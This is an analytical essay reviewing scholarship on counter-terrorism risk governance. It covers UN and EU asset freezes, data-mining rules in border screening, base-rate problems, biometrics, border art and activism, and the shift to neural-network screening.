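The most important legal challenge came from Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN listed in October 2001, and Al Barakaat, a foundation in Sweden. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation that froze their assets, as far as it applied to them, because the EU had not told them the reasons for the freeze or given them an effective way to contest it. But the court left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The EU then sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and kept him on its list.

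The court's final judgment in the case, in July 2013, went further, holding that at least one of the reasons for a listing must have a solid factual basis and that the authorities must establish this if the person challenges it. The listed person does not have to prove innocence. For EU asset freezes, this reversed the shift in the burden of proof that Aradau and van Munster had found in the treatment of the Belmarsh prisoners. The judges did not reject preemptive freezing as such, so their rulings made the practice fairer and more secure in law. By the time Kadi won, the UN had already removed his name from its list, eleven years after adding it.

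In 2009 the Security Council also created an independent Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from what is now the Islamic State and al-Qaeda list. The Ombudsperson considers whether there is enough information to provide a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing, a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Since 2011 the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the Council's sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the full Council. In Resolution 2734 of June 2024 the Council extended the office until June 2027.

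The Council can also remove people for political reasons. In November 2025 it voted to take Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, off the list because it wanted to deal with him, although he had once led al-Qaeda's Syrian branch. He did not need to show that the original listing had been a mistake.

### Amoore on risk and legal decision

Amoore's chapter in the book is about consultants, culture and the camp. Her most closely related article, *Risk before Justice*, discusses private expertise and Guantánamo as part of a wider argument about law. She argues that risk assessments precede and replace legal decisions. They can lead to detention, deportation or an asset freeze without the evidence a court would require.

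Amoore's main example is a dispute over British citizens' right to visit the United States without a visa. After police broke up an apparent plot against transatlantic aircraft in August 2006, Chertoff discussed withdrawing this right from "British citizens of Pakistani origin". The two governments settled instead on more screening and shared data. Chertoff said the data let officials look at conduct instead of race or ethnicity. Amoore replies that a system that takes into account past trips to Pakistan, or money sent there, withdraws the right by other means.

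That is too strong. A visa requirement would have burdened every British citizen of Pakistani origin, while screening burdens only those the system selects. The two would burden nearly the same people only if trips and payments weighed heavily in the scores, which outsiders cannot check because the government kept the scoring method secret. The secrecy does support another of Amoore's points, because travellers usually cannot find out their score or correct it, whereas a person refused a visa at least knows that an official has made a decision.

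Amoore thinks law still operates in these programmes. In 2006 the European Court of Justice annulled the agreement that supplied European passenger data to the United States because the EU had used the wrong legal basis, but it did not uphold the complaint about privacy. Governments could then negotiate new agreements that gave the screening legal authority. Amoore also finds more law at Guantánamo than the usual picture of a lawless camp suggests. She draws on the legal scholar Fleur Johns, who showed that officials there put prisoners through elaborate stages of screening and classification.

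Consultants and technology companies, such as Accenture and IBM, appear in the argument as experts on evidence. They had commercial methods for finding links in data, which supporters claimed could have revealed the 2001 plot. Amoore thinks such claims change what counts as evidence, because a link between records becomes a reason to act against somebody who has done nothing yet. She adds that the practice is not wholly new, since courts have long let experts predict whether a person is dangerous.

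Amoore sees some hope in lawsuits because they brought hidden programmes to public attention, but she doubts that privacy rights are enough. When airports tested scanners that produced images of passengers' naked bodies, lawyers asked who would store the images and with what safeguards. Amoore objects that this approach reduces the passenger to a set of separate interests, much as the screening does. She wants courts to recognise whole persons, including non-citizens whom civil liberties law overlooks. However, she does not say what rule a judge should apply instead, and limits on storage at least give passengers something to enforce.

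### Routine management or emergency power

Ericson and Amoore describe risk and the exception as closely connected, but other scholars think they should be kept apart. Rens van Munster, for example, argued in 2005 that securitisation justifies emergency measures against an enemy, while risk management is the long-term administration of populations.

*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) gives this division a firmer basis by distinguishing threats, which directly cause harm, from risks, which concern the conditions that make harm possible. Arresting a bomber, for instance, deals with a threat, while regulating the sale of chemicals deals with a risk. Corry calls presenting an issue as a risk "riskification" and says it encourages long-term precaution. Corry tests the idea on climate change, which scholars had often described as securitised. Governments usually respond to climate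 change with targets and plans, which an emergency model explains poorly.

William Clapton disagreed in 2020, arguing that governments have also used risk to justify emergency measures. His cases are Donald Trump's travel ban and border wall. His later book, *Immigration, Risk, and Security Under the Trump Administration*, examines how that administration presented immigration as a national security issue and why it chose these two responses.

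Trump's first travel order, in January 2017, barred nationals of seven mainly Muslim countries for 90 days while officials reviewed vetting procedures. After courts blocked it, Trump issued a revised version in March. Carafano defended that version in *The Culture War Surrounding Trump's Travel Restrictions*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation. He denied that the restrictions were anti-Muslim and wrote that the American response should "stay ahead of" a changing threat. Trump issued a third version in September, after officials assessed nearly 200 countries on their identity documents, information sharing and the risks they posed. It had no end date, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2018. President Biden revoked it in 2021, and Trump introduced a new ban, at first on twelve countries, in June 2025.

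The September version is Clapton's best evidence, because a risk assessment supplied the official justification for excluding whole nationalities. A sceptic could answer that Trump had called for a ban on Muslims during his campaign, before any assessment existed, and that the risk language was a legal cover. Even that would support Clapton, since the cover succeeded in court. The wall is weaker evidence for Clapton, because although Trump declared a national emergency in 2019 to pay for it with military funds, he spoke of an "invasion", which is closer to Corry's idea of a threat.

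The 2017 ban also qualifies Amoore's account of the British case. In 2007 American officials preferred scoring individuals to excluding a group, and Chertoff presented this as an improvement on crude profiling. The government that imposed the ban excluded groups even though it had far more data for scoring individuals.

Corry and Clapton are partly answering different questions. Corry asks how the reasoning behind risk differs from the reasoning behind emergency, while Clapton asks how politicians have used risk. The distinction between risk and emergency can be clear in theory even if governments ignore it. Heng and McDonagh apply a similar distinction to recent history, arguing that the Bush administration's reliance on military force held back genuinely risk-based policies against terrorism.

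Asset freezing is hard to classify as either an emergency power or routine administration. Executive Order 13224 rests on a national emergency that Bush declared in 2001 and later presidents have renewed every year, yet bank employees carry it out as part of their ordinary work. The book's claim that governments exercise power through risk does not depend on which view is right. But the history of these freezes suggests that critics cannot leave emergency powers to constitutional lawyers, as they could if risk were only routine administration. If a court ended the emergency, the American freezes would lose their legal basis, but banks would still have their own reasons to refuse the same customers.

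## Sorting people by data, and how they resist

Much of the software that banks and border agencies used after 2001 to choose whom to question came out of research on shopping. In 1993 Rakesh Agrawal, a computer scientist at IBM, and two colleagues published a method for finding which goods customers tend to buy together. Ten years later, according to Amoore and de Goede, algorithms of this kind were a mainstay of homeland security systems. By then Agrawal was talking about characteristics such as "financial support, Islamic leaders" that programmers would write into the rules.

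### From the till to the border

An association rule has the form "if A and B, then C". In an invented example, 100 of a supermarket's receipts list both bread and butter, and 60 of those also list jam. The rule "if bread and butter, then jam" therefore holds for 60% of the receipts that list bread and butter. Data miners call this percentage the rule's *confidence*.

Confidence alone can mislead. If 600 of the 1,000 receipts list jam, then 60% of all customers buy it, and knowing that a customer has bread and butter doesn't help predict whether they will buy jam. If only 120 receipts list jam, a customer with bread and butter is five times as likely as the average customer to buy it, and the manager might move the shelves closer together without needing to know why people combine the three.

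*Data derivatives* (Amoore, 2011) describes rules of the same form in e-Borders, a British programme for scoring people who entered or left the country. In one illustration, if a traveller has previously been to Pakistan, stayed for more than three months and flown on a ticket that somebody else bought, the system flags them for detention. In another, a cash payment, a choice of meal and a particular route lead to a second search. Software designers worked out the rules with immigration, customs and counter-terrorism officers, discussing, for example, what age range to set for a route that drug couriers used.

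In the shopping example, jam is on the receipt, so an analyst can count how often people buy it with bread and butter. The last part of a border rule, however, is an instruction to an officer. Travel records contained hardly any confirmed terrorists, so nobody could have counted how often people with a certain ticket and a certain meal turned out to be plotting. Officers had to supply the connection from experience or suspicion, and prejudice could enter at the same point. Amoore and de Goede's description of these rules as "racialised" is easier to defend by pointing to the officers' judgment than by arguing that the mathematics is biased.

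Amoore compares a risk flag to a financial derivative, a contract that traders can buy and sell without owning the asset it is based on. Similarly, agencies can share a flag without sharing the life story behind it. An officer who sees the flag may not learn that the traveller's aunt paid for the ticket.

Amoore relied partly on interviews with software designers and on suppliers' advertising, which are good evidence of what the industry hoped to do. But the Home Office dismissed Raytheon, the lead contractor for e-Borders, in 2010, and Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2015 that e-Borders and its successors had cost at least £830 million without delivering the planned system.

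### Ten plotters among ten million travellers

Even a system that works as planned can flag mostly harmless people when the people it looks for are very rare. Suppose 10 of 10 million travellers are plotting an attack, and a test catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 100,000 harmless people, so only about 1 in 10,000 of those it flags is a plotter.

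The test is still informative, because a flag raises the chance that a traveller is a plotter from one in a million to one in 10,000. Its value depends on what officials do next. Interviewing everyone flagged for ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, roughly a year's work for nine officers. A government could afford that, but the officers would still have to recognise one plotter among 10,000 nervous or irritated travellers. If officials instead detain everyone flagged, they imprison 100,000 innocent people. For even half of the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one traveller in a million.

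Nobody can properly measure how well such a test works either. A credit card company sees thousands of confirmed frauds and soon finds out whether its software was right. Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper of the libertarian Cato Institute argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that terrorism is too rare to provide the patterns that commercial prediction depends on.

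False alarms can at least lead to corrections. Amoore reports that one e-Borders rule flagged one-way tickets that a third party had bought less than five days before travel. It produced clusters of false alarms on routes to ski resorts, because insurers buy such tickets to bring injured skiers home. The team adjusted the rule for those routes. Amoore concludes that the system is indifferent to error, since even a wrong flag helps to refine it. The example supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, because somebody noticed a mistake, found its cause and fixed it. When the system misses a plotter, the designers can't learn from the mistake until after an attack.

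### Has screening worked?

An early passenger-screening system, CAPPS, selected several of the hijackers on 11 September 2001, including Khalid al-Mihdhar. As a result, airline staff held back their checked luggage until they had boarded, but did nothing else. Correctly selecting these men did not stop the hijackings because the response was designed for a different kind of attack.

The strongest findings against screening concern searches for unknown plotters. In October 2008, a few months after *Risk and the War on Terror* came out, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that automatically identifying terrorists through data mining was not feasible. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, reported that it had found no case in which the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records had made a concrete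 difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation.

Officials had defended that programme by saying that people hardly ever looked at the records. According to Aradau and Blanke (2015) in *The (Big) Data-security assemblage*, an NSA director told a court that analysts reviewed only a very small percentage of them. President Obama added that the agency collected metadata, such as the length of a call, and that nobody was listening to the conversation. Drawing on computer science, Aradau and Blanke reply that computers handle metadata more easily than speech because metadata already has a regular structure, so the supposedly harmless part of a call is the most useful part for automated analysis. Their argument undermines the claim that the programme was harmless, but it doesn't show whether the programme was effective.

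Searches that begin with a known person or a specific lead have a better record. Faisal Shahzad tried to bomb Times Square in May 2010. Investigators had already identified him when, two days after the attempt, border officers used passenger records to find him on a plane about to leave New York for Dubai. Another NSA programme collected the communications of particular foreigners abroad. The oversight board that criticised the telephone programme reported in July 2014 that this other programme had helped uncover previously unknown plots.

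European figures fall somewhere between these results. The European Commission's 2020 review of passenger-data screening reported that automated checks had flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019. Staff reviewed these flags and discarded about four in five, referring 0.11% of all passengers to the police and other authorities. This suggests that human review matters a great deal. The Commission considered the system useful and selective. But its figures cover serious crimes such as drug trafficking as well as terrorism, and they don't include how many of the referred passengers had done anything wrong.

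The editors therefore had good reason to doubt that travel or communications data could effectively predict unknown attackers, but their doubts were too broad if they covered every use of such data.

### Fast lanes and their opposite

The book's border chapters are mostly about how sorting affects travellers, whether or not it stops attacks. Matthew Sparke contrasts privileged travellers with people whom states subject to exceptional treatment. He had earlier studied the border between Washington State and British Columbia, where two successive schemes, PACE and NEXUS, gave approved travellers a faster crossing. He linked these schemes to an increasingly market-oriented idea of citizenship.

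To join NEXUS, one such scheme, an applicant pays a fee, passes checks by the American and Canadian governments, gives fingerprints and attends an interview. The fee, which has been $120 for five years' membership since October 2024, is a minor obstacle. A criminal record or the wrong nationality is a bigger one, so the privilege is less like a product for sale than the comparison with a market suggests.

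Officials can defend fast lanes as a way to concentrate on riskier people. In the invented example above, if half of the travellers joined a trusted-traveller scheme and no plotter did, the test would wrongly flag 50,000 people instead of 100,000. But a flagged person would still have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a plotter.

Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria, had the opposite experience. Canadian police became interested in him after he met a man they were already investigating. In September 2002 American officials detained him while he was changing planes in New York and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian inquiry found in 2006 that there was no evidence against him and that the police had given the Americans inaccurate information. Investigators have good reason to follow up a meeting with a suspect, but officials treated Arar's association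 with one as if it were the result of an investigation.

### Migration as a security problem

William Walters's chapter is about the link between migration and security. The most closely related work is his handbook chapter in *Migration and Security* (Walters, 2010). He begins it by pointing out that "migration and security" sounds natural, while "migration and democracy" sounds odd. He asks how the first phrase came to seem so obvious, when people could also discuss migration as a matter of labour or of responsibility towards foreigners.

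Walters thinks it takes too much for granted to say that migration became a security concern because the world changed. In that explanation, civil wars and cheap travel increased migration, and the attacks of 2001 showed that dangerous people could move with everybody else. He reviews research on how politicians and newspapers present migrants as threats, and sometimes as trafficking victims who need the state's protection. In both cases the speaker also portrays the nation, either as a community under attack or as a rescuer.

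Governments continue to fortify borders despite much evidence that fortification fails. Speeches alone can't explain why, and Walters points to the people with a stake in fortification, including officials whose careers depend on border control and companies that sell detection equipment. He also stresses how ordinary the work of border security is. Lorry drivers take part when they check their vehicles for stowaways, and so do the people who design official forms.

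Walters even calls security policy the problem rather than the answer, because it crowds out other ways of thinking about migration. The argument is persuasive for measures that have little to do with terrorism. The hijackers of 2001 entered the United States on visas, so a fence in the desert would not have stopped them. The argument is less helpful to an official who has specific evidence against a visitor and must decide whether to admit them.

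### The body as a document

In her chapter, Charlotte Epstein examines what biometrics, the measurement of bodily features such as fingerprints, does for the state. Congress put biometrics at the centre of border management in 2002, but Epstein shows that the trend began before the September 11 attacks. Some American airports had run biometric schemes for trusted travellers since 1993, and police scanned the crowd at the Super Bowl in Tampa in January 2001.

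A biometric system records a physical feature and converts it into a numerical template. When the person returns, software calculates how similar a new reading is to the template. No two readings are identical, so the operator has to choose how much similarity counts as a match. A stricter setting accepts fewer impostors but turns away more genuine travellers.

Early biometric systems allowed both fraud and injustice. *The Birth of Biometric Security* describes how the researcher Tsutomu Matsumoto got past an unfamiliar system in under an hour with fake fingerprints moulded from Gummi Bear sweets. It also mentions people in the United States who went to prison because of false matches. Even a correct match establishes only that a traveller is the person officials recorded earlier, not what that person intends to do.

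Epstein argues that biometrics made the state stronger, although some observers saw the growing role of private technology companies as a retreat of the state. The United States required 27 allied countries to issue biometric passports if their citizens were to keep visa-free travel, and the biometrics industry gained a large customer. Epstein reads engineering manuals alongside Foucault and concludes that the border system treats a foreigner as a moving body to inspect and hardly at all as a person with political rights. She adds that the dangerous body remains a blind spot at the centre of the system because the state cannot fully grasp what it is looking for.

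Her main example is US VISIT, which began in 2004 by taking two fingerprints and a photograph from many foreign visitors. Kabatoff (2010), in *Subject to predicate risk, governance and the event of terrorism*, describes such programmes as a new infrastructure for identifying people who enter and leave the country. Congress had asked for exit checks too, but for years they hardly existed.

The Department of Homeland Security moved to complete it with a final rule published in October 2025. Since 26 December 2025, the rule has allowed border officers to photograph all non-citizens when they enter or leave, and has removed exemptions for children under 14 and people over 79. The department expected to need three to five years to cover all commercial airports and seaports. It keeps non-citizens' photographs for up to 75 years but discards those of American citizens within 12 hours, so Epstein's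 contrast between a citizen with rights and a foreign body under inspection now lies partly in how long the department keeps their photographs.

### Artists, migrants and the "ruse"

The book's final part covers people who mock or evade these controls. Rita Raley writes about *tactical media*, short artistic interventions that disturb a system without trying to overthrow it. Her *Border Hacks*, an undated draft with the same main title as her chapter, discusses the yellow signs that warned drivers near San Diego about migrants running across the motorway. In 2005 an art group called DoEAT gave the signs' silhouettes of a fleeing family new captions, including "Wanted", "Free Market" and "Now Hiring". "Wanted" is a pun, because employers wanted the migrants' labour and the police wanted to arrest them.

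Other artists made things that people could use. For a festival in 2005, Judi Werthein designed a training shoe with a compass, a small torch and an insole printed with a map of crossing routes. She gave some pairs to migrants, and a boutique in San Diego sold others for $215, which had cost $17 a pair to make in China.

On 1 May 2006 the Electronic Disturbance Theater organised a "virtual sit-in" against the websites of the Minutemen, civilian groups that patrolled the border. Participants' computers repeatedly requested nonexistent files with names such as "Justice" or the names of people who had died crossing. The requests slowed the sites and filled their error logs with these names.

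Raley defends such actions with an argument from the political scientist Peter Andreas, who described border control as a public performance as well as a means of stopping people. If fences and patrols are partly a show, artists can compete with it by staging performances of their own. Ricardo Dominguez, who helped develop the sit-ins, acknowledged their limits, saying that disrupting the Mexican government's website would not affect its tanks.

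Border officials could also take the art literally. In November 2005 they stopped the artist Luis Hernandez at Denver airport and found his computer game about smuggling through tunnels under the border. They made him play it, questioned him about real tunnels and terrorism, deported him to Mexico and barred him from the United States for five years. The incident supports Raley's view that the games were unsettling, but it also shows that officials could impose more lasting consequences than the artists could.

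The group's successor, Electronic Disturbance Theater 2.0, later moved closer to practical aid. Its Transborder Immigrant Tool, examined in *Queer Provisionality* (Reed, 2015), was an unfinished phone app that combined poetry with satellite navigation and guidance for people crossing the border.

Susan Bibler Coutin's chapter is about immigrants who subvert talk of risk. Maurer cites its phrase "nonlinear temporalities" as an example of what escapes attempts to control the future. For example, a 1997 law allowed some Salvadorans in the United States, whom Coutin writes about in her book *Nations of Emigrants* (2007), to count years of residence without papers towards permanent legal status. Rent receipts and payslips that had been evidence of an offence became evidence for letting them stay. Such a reversal would be hard to reconcile with any score based on the2 assumption that a person's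 past is fixed evidence of future danger.

Maurer's foreword describes both the artists and the immigrants with the French verb *ruser*, the source of the English "ruse", which referred to a hunted animal doubling back to escape the dogs. Maurer suggests that complicated risk models may also be a ruse, because they can disguise older forms of power. He then asks whether critics should simply declare their opposition, or defend justice and judgement against calculation, and answers, "No. One must also ruse with risk."

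Maurer's reasons are partly historical. Before "probable" referred to statistics, it described the weight of an argument, and prudent people judged what to do without figures. He thinks this older kind of judgement never disappeared and that calculation makes no sense without it. The e-Borders team's work supports his view, since officers' hunches decided which data mattered. A critic who sets pure justice against pure calculation therefore misdescribes both. However, Maurer offers no method for rusing and doesn't say how to tell a successful ruse from a failed one.

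A more serious difficulty is that terrorists can use tricks too. In 2002 two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, showed how a group could defeat the CAPPS screening system. It could send its members on harmless flights, see which of them were never selected for extra checks, and give those members the bomb. An artist, a migrant and an attacker can all use a trick that exposes a weak rule, and officials can cite this as a reason to keep their rules secret and change them often.

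Conventional politics has sometimes achieved more than art. Salter's conclusion to the book lists programmes that public and political pressure stopped or cut back, including Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of records for signs of terrorism. Congress ended its funding in 2003, although intelligence agencies reportedly continued some of the research under other names. Art can't remove a name from a database, but it can make a hidden practice visible and ridiculous, which may help a political campaign against it.

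### When the rules change by themselves

In *Datawars*, written for the twentieth anniversary of the attacks, Amoore and de Goede revise the technical side of their account. They say that association rules underpinned border and financial security in the first decade, and that deep neural networks increasingly generated the rules in the second.

An officer can read a rule about cash payments and one-way tickets and object to it. A neural network doesn't use written rules like this. Engineers supply many examples, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the network's outputs fit the examples. The trained network may sort travellers accurately even though nobody can briefly explain why it selected a particular person.

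Amoore and de Goede connect this change with a "mobile norm", which shifts with the data. People cannot know in advance which behaviour will count as suspicious, whereas drivers know how to avoid a fine because a speed limit is fixed. They argue that this weakens legal challenges to racism, because a complainant has no stable criterion to contest.

The break with the earlier period is less sharp than this suggests. Agrawal's method already found patterns automatically, and people then chose which ones to use. Amoore wrote of a mobile norm in 2011, when the e-Borders team was still adjusting its rules by hand. One official told her that an anomaly was "only self-evident on this particular day". A journey with several legs by sea, paid for in cash, might look suspicious until an officer realised that the traveller was a contract seaman going home. Neural networks made such shifts faster and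 harder to interpret, but people still choose the training examples, the threshold for flagging someone and what happens to that person afterwards. Neural networks also don't solve the problem of rare events, because they too have few confirmed plotters to learn from.

*Datawars* also gives more attention to physical violence. Amoore and de Goede describe two Somali nomads who were suing the Dutch state over a 2014 American drone strike in which they had lost relatives and limbs. Dutch marines had taken part in a European anti-piracy mission that collected telephone and location data, which the Americans were thought to have used for targeting. If that is right, the data contributed to deaths and injuries, not only to delays and exclusions. The claim had not yet been tested in court when the article appeared.

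Amoore develops the point about algorithms in *Cloud Ethics* (2020), where she argues that they help set the limits of what a border crossing or a public protest can be. On this view, an algorithm that marks a protest as abnormal both describes the protesters and affects what they can do.

*Datawars* ends by asking how anyone can intervene in an algorithm that constantly adjusts its own criteria for suspicion. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave one answer in June 2022, in a case that a Belgian human rights group had brought over passenger records. It held that authorities must set their screening criteria in advance, and it prohibited self-learning systems that could change the criteria or their weights without human review. The ruling covers passenger screening under EU law, but not the software banks use to monitor their customers.
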